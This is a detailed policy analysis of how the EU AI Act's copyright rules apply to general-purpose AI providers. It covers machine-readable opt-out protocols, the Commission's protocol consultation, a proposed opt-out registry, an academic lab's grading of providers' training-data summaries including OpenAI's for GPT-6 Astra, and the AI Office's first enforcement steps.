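| Tool | Where the opt-out sits | What it can express | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | On the website | Which crawlers may visit which pages | Wide, according to Quinn |
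| TDMRep | On the website | Whether mining is reserved, with an optional link to licence terms | Below 3%, according to Bitkom |
| C2PA with the CAWG statement | In a signed record attached to the file | Separate choices for different kinds of mining and training | Fewer than 50 signed images, according to Bitkom |
| IPTC data mining field | In the metadata of an image or video | Whether mining or AI training is allowed | Not yet wide, according to Quinn |

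Signatories have to respect an opt-out protocol only if it qualifies in one of two ways. It qualifies if an international or European standardisation organisation has adopted it. It also qualifies if it is state-of-the-art and technically implementable, rightsholders have widely adopted it (taking different cultural sectors into account), and rightsholders, AI providers and others have generally agreed on it in discussions at EU level.

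The final text is stricter than the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which referred to a "cross-industry standard-setting process" instead of formal adoption and did not mention technical implementability. TDMRep came out of a World Wide Web Consortium community group and never became one of the consortium's official standards, so it probably has to qualify by agreement. That route is circular, because publishers have little reason to adopt a protocol that crawlers ignore, and signatories need not respect it until publishers have adopted it widely.

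### The Commission's list

To broker the agreement, the Commission ran a survey from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. It planned to follow this with an information session, two workshops and a final list of protocols. The survey text in Open Future's *Stakeholder’s consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026) indicates that the list would also guide how providers meet Article 53(1)(c) more generally. The list could therefore affect Meta and xAI, since the AI Office also supervises providers that have not signed the Code.

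The survey covered seven tools besides robots.txt, including TDMRep and C2PA but not the IPTC field. Most were not in use. Open Future replied that one registry had attracted several million entries but was no longer accessible, and that a file format from the same developer seemed abandoned. It said a third tool was not yet operating. Bitkom described two more as unfinished or untested. Open Future had seen only limited use of the remaining two, TDMRep and C2PA, for opt-outs.

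CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*, a note from an association of picture agencies, describes "strong disagreement" in the survey's results. The first workshop took place on 2 June 2026, and CEPIC published *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) eight days later. According to the Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI* (2026), a commentary from the technology trade body CCIA, participants of all kinds disagreed and the Commission delayed the second workshop. The final list does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

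The Commission let rightsholders' associations take part in the workshops but excluded technology trade associations. The CCIA complains that this left AI developers underrepresented, but the Commission invited every provider that had signed the Code, so the developers with the most at stake could represent themselves.

The CCIA also argues that the Commission would exceed its mandate if it imposed technical standards unilaterally. The Code's wording offers some protection against this, because a list without general agreement would not bind signatories.

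Its technical objections are stronger in some places than in others:

- **Conflicting signals.** A site might reserve all mining through TDMRep while its robots.txt admits GPTBot. This is a real difficulty for a crawler, although a rule that the stricter signal prevails would resolve it, and a developer with a licence would not need the exception anyway.
- **Lost metadata.** Web platforms routinely strip metadata when they compress files. That makes asset-based opt-outs unreliable, but it is no reason to ignore the ones that survive. CEPIC points out that IPTC metadata has carried rights information with pictures for more than 20 years and wants the Commission to recognise it.
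- **Unproven ownership.** Anyone can alter a file's metadata, and a C2PA signature does not establish who owns the copyright. The same is true of robots.txt, since a site's operator can open or close access to pictures that belong to others.

The CCIA would leave the work to international standards bodies, above all the IETF. One worldwide vocabulary would suit developers and rightsholders better than a European list, and the Code already requires signatories to respect a protocol that such a body adopts. But the IETF has been slow. It began work on AI preferences nearly two years ago, and Keller reported in December 2025 that the draft vocabulary had only two defined terms and no consensus on either. By November 2026, Cooper found that the group had largely settled its definition of "AI training" and provisionally agreed on most of "search", but was still arguing about live retrieval and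 related uses. The experts who wrote the Code included the EU-level process because they expected standards to take time, but so far neither that process nor the standards work has produced a result.

### The burden on rightsholders

Even with a perfect protocol, rightsholders would still have to find and mark their works. Individuals and small businesses told a British government consultation that this was impossible across many platforms and copies, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, and the government shelved its plan for a similar exception. Better tools can make objecting easier, but the EU's Code could not have removed this burden, which comes from the Copyright Directive itself.

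The most ambitious proposal is an EU registry of opt-outs, which Creative Commons supports. A study for the Commission concluded that one could be useful if it relied on digital fingerprints. Software would compute a short code from the work's content, the rightsholder would register the code with an opt-out, and developers would compare it with the codes of files they had collected. The code stays stable when someone renames a file, converts it to another format or makes a nearly identical copy. The photographer could then opt out once for the magazine, the blog and a third party's dataset, if developers checked the registry before training.

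Bitkom objects that even a modest error rate would produce huge numbers of false matches across the web, and that comparing so many files would take a lot of computing power. The registry in the study would not adjudicate ownership, so someone would also have to deal with people who register works they do not own. If the EU made registration the only way to opt out, it would risk breaching the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which forbids countries from making copyright protection depend on formalities. The European Commission therefore describes the registry as a complementary means of opting out, so developers would have to consult it in addition to robots.txt and any other protocols the law requires them to respect.

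## What providers have published and how the rules are enforced

The largest developers published no training-data summaries for most of the disclosure duty's first year. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised OpenAI and Google for describing their training data only briefly in their model cards, the general documentation that comes with a model. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not yet published summaries using the Commission's template.

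The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, keeps a running record of what providers publish. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the lab's first search, in January 2026. The lab first checked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found no summaries. It found four for smaller models, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI. A fifth document, which Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model, resembled the template but did not carry its title. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that month that they were working on understanding the requirements.

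The large developers began to publish as the AI Office's enforcement powers approached. Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 2 July 2026, but it was due by November 2025, when the model went on the EU market. In mid-2026 Maynard, who compiled a separate dataset, counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers, with none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. All three had published by 7 August, when the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) appeared. By early December, the lab's index, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries and listed 46 models that the lab thought should have one but didn't.

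The lab calls the list of 46 preliminary, and it could both include models that don't belong and omit others that do. Google has the most entries, with 14, followed by Anthropic with six and OpenAI with four. One of Google's is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro summary lists as part of the model family it covers. The list has no Chinese models, although the published summaries include none from Alibaba or Moonshot either. The count of 80 also includes documents that are not yet due. Microsoft published 12 of the 16 summaries awaiting a grade, and some of its 12 describe old models such as Phi-1, for which it doesn't need a summary until August 2027.

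Some summaries are public but hard to find. In August, the lab reported that OpenAI linked to its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act instead of from the models' documentation. The lab also said it had found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages more or less by accident. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that the AI Office host all the summaries on one portal.

### How the lab grades a summary

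Blankvoort and colleagues break the template down into 242 questions. For example, the field for the provider's name and contact details becomes two questions, one about each. An evaluator gives each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 points and weights the points by the question's importance. Questions about clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency score, and those about accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness score. The lab converts both scores to percentages and then to grades from A+ to F.

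In the first study, the Swiss AI Initiative's language model Apertus scored 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness, the highest marks of the five. Microsoft's Phi-4 document scored 33.3% and 24.5%. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

The large developers' grades in early December were mostly Cs and Ds:

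| Provider | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative, for comparison | Apertus | A | A+ |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | MAI Code 1.1 Flash | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
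| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.0 Pro | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The grades show fairly well which providers made an effort, but they are poor evidence of who has broken the law. The researchers chose the weights themselves and acknowledge that they have not tested the method with rightsholders, providers or the AI Office. Mozilla, which helped develop the stricter blueprint that the Commission only partly adopted, funded the study and employs one of its three authors. One evaluator scored each document and a second checked the scores, which is a weaker safeguard than having both score it independently. Under the paper's stated method, each total is the average of the section scores, but the published totals differ slightly from those averages. Apertus would have 95.2% for transparency under that method, not 92.9%.

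The AI Accountability Lab counts optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward providers who disclose more than the minimum. A provider that filled in every compulsory field perfectly could still lose marks. The lab's page for one OpenAI model, *GPT-5.5* (2026), lists faults as minor as a slightly incorrect date format.

The calculation excludes questions that do not apply, which favours providers with simple training data over developers that crawled millions of sites. Bria AI, which says it trained only on licensed data, scored 94.7% for usefulness. The template requires very little information about such data. Apertus scored 100% for the transparency of its crawling section, but most of the questions there did not apply, apparently because the Swiss AI Initiative ran no crawler of its own.

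Averaging can also hide a serious omission, so the individual entries matter more to a rightsholder than the grades. OpenAI scored 73.1% for transparency in the crawling section for GPT-5.5, even though the lab found that the company had not properly supplied the domains, the most important item there. Google names no public dataset in its Gemini 3 Pro summary, yet it has a better grade for usefulness than OpenAI, which names one.

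### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before OpenAI put the model on the EU market, so it met the deadline. It follows the template's structure and is seven pages long.

| Part of the form | OpenAI's entry | Main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The top band for text, images, audio and video | None |
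| Public datasets | Common Crawl, with a general description of the rest | No version; no image, audio or video dataset named |
| Commercial licences | "Other", with a note about partnerships | The form asks for yes or no |
| Other private datasets | Yes, from unnamed third parties | Almost no description of the content |
| Crawling | GPTBot, from about March 2013 to May 2026 | Kinds of site instead of domain names |
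| User data | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings | Details left to linked pages |
| Synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus internal and third-party models | No account of what the other models were trained on |
| Opt-outs | robots.txt instructions for GPTBot | No other protocol named |
| Illegal content | Measures that "may include" filters and classifiers | Unclear which ones OpenAI used |

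Common Crawl releases its archive of web pages in dated versions. If OpenAI had named the versions it used, a publisher could have checked whether its pages were in them. Most providers that use Common Crawl don't name the versions they used, according to the lab's August post.

OpenAI also ticked images, audio and video under public datasets without naming a dataset for any of them. That would be correct only if no dataset exceeded the template's 3% threshold, so OpenAI would have had to use at least 34 public datasets for each type. OpenAI may have used that many, but it doesn't say so.

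OpenAI's entry on opt-outs in public datasets goes further than the Code of Practice requires. OpenAI says it "takes steps" to apply robots.txt signals for GPTBot to domains in such datasets, where the signals are available. The entry does not make clear how many sites this covers, or whether OpenAI checks the robots.txt file from the time of the original crawl or a later version.

On licensing, OpenAI ticked "Other" and explained that its partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content, access to private archives, or both. A deal to show news articles in ChatGPT is different from a licence to train on them, but a provider with both kinds of deal could tick "yes" and explain this in a comment. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's answer whether it has bought any training licences.

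The template calls for the names of the top 10% of crawled domains, but OpenAI instead lists categories, including academic and patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals". It is unclear whether the last category includes regional newspapers. The collection period is also puzzling because it starts more than two years before OpenAI was founded in December 2015. OpenAI may have included pages that others had collected, but it names only its own crawler in the entry.

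OpenAI uses the US Trade Representative's Notorious Markets list as a "signal" for excluding pirate sites, but does not say that it excludes every site on the list. The Code relies instead on European courts and authorities, and OpenAI mentions no European source. A site that a French court had ruled against could be missing from the American list.

The synthetic data entry refers readers to other documents that may not exist. OpenAI names "GPT-5.6" as one source but has released several models under that name. The lab found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra. OpenAI might not need full summaries for Sol and Terra if they are only modified versions of Luna, though the lab leans toward treating them as separate models.

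### How other providers compare

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, is vaguer than OpenAI's on the points that matter most to rightsholders. Where the form asks for large public datasets, Google writes that its data comes from sectors "such as educational, government, legal, and research". It gives almost the same answer for the domains it crawled. For the collection period, it gives a cut-off date of January 2025 but no start date. Google does explain its Google-Extended signal and links to a list of its crawlers.

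Google uses a single Gemini summary for at least eight models, including image and live-audio versions, and the AI Accountability Lab doubts that they are similar enough to share one. The summary for Google's open model Gemma 4 differs only minimally from the Gemini summary, according to the lab's *Gemma 4*. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models within a family, and the lab found that these often differ in important ways.

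The lab found other faults in August. Mistral did not give the name of its crawler, which a publisher needs to block it individually in robots.txt. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date but did not say when it collected the rest. In the section on illegal content in its summary for Grok, xAI did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

The Swiss AI Initiative filled in every field of the template for Apertus, marking those that did not apply. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend the completed summary as an example for other providers. It shows that the template is usable, though a company with a large private web crawl might not be able to complete it as easily.

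The lab reported on 7 August that no provider had named the sites it had crawled. OpenAI did not do so in September either, and no large developer appears to have done so by early December. The template's wording may have given them an excuse, because it calls the field a "summary of the most relevant domain names crawled", and a list of categories is loosely a summary. The excuse is weak, since the instructions for the field call for a list of domain names and the European Commission's FAQ promises rightsholders one.

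Developers also have legal reasons to avoid naming sites. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and an official list that included reddit.com would be useful evidence in such a case. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that the EU may inadvertently create legal exposure for providers by making them disclose their sources. The Act is partly meant to create such exposure, at least within the EU.

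### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk, the category with the strictest duties, received extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

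The European Commission required more than 30 companies to describe how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said in an interview for the article that the Commission chose developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security and safety. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but a spokesman quoted by Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* said they are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

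The regulator therefore aimed its copyright questions first at companies that had stayed silent. A provider that had published a vague summary and answered the informal questions met neither criterion, so some of the large developers with poor grades may have received no copyright request. This was a sensible start for a small regulator, because it is easier to prove that a document is missing than that it is inadequate, but it did little about the missing domain lists.

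The requests may have persuaded some companies to publish. The AI Accountability Lab's index, *Discovered Public Summaries*, had 44 entries in late August, none from ByteDance, DeepSeek, Midjourney, NVIDIA or Tencent. All five had entries by early December. But the Commission has not said whether it wrote to them, and some may already have been preparing summaries.

### From a request to a fine

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, identifies three powers that the Commission exercises through the AI Office. It can demand documentation under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate models under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. For a provider that has published no summary, the process could go like this:

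1. The AI Office asks informally how the provider complies.
2. If the provider does not answer, the Office sends a formal request for information, which the provider is legally obliged to answer.
3. If the provider ignores that as well, the Commission can issue a further request and then fine it for failing to respond.
4. If the provider answers but still has no summary, the Commission can request that it publish one.
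5. As a last resort, the Commission can fine it for breaching the duty itself, up to the 3% maximum.

Evaluating the model would add little in such a case, because the Office can see that a summary is missing without testing anything, and a model's answers don't reliably show which sites its developer crawled. Documents such as crawl records would be much more useful.

### What the AI Office checks

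The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, as the Law Society of Ireland explains. It does not assess individual works or decide copyright disputes, so rightsholders still have to prove infringement.

Within these limits, the Office could still tell OpenAI to replace its categories with domain names, or Google to name its large public datasets, without examining individual articles or photographs. It could then demand the crawl records and check that the list contained the top 10%. The lab sees only what providers publish, so it cannot check the list against those records, and its correctness score can't establish that a provider told the truth.

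Mätzler reports that the Office has launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, which can help it find false or incomplete entries. An employee who knows that a company left sites off its list could report the omission, which an outside publisher would usually have no way of noticing.

The AI Office has not publicly said whether listing categories of sites satisfies the template, and it does not appear to have fined anyone over a public summary as of early December 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on a case about safety incidents at AI laboratories, not training data. In December, the lab's index still described the Office's investigation of the summaries as under way.
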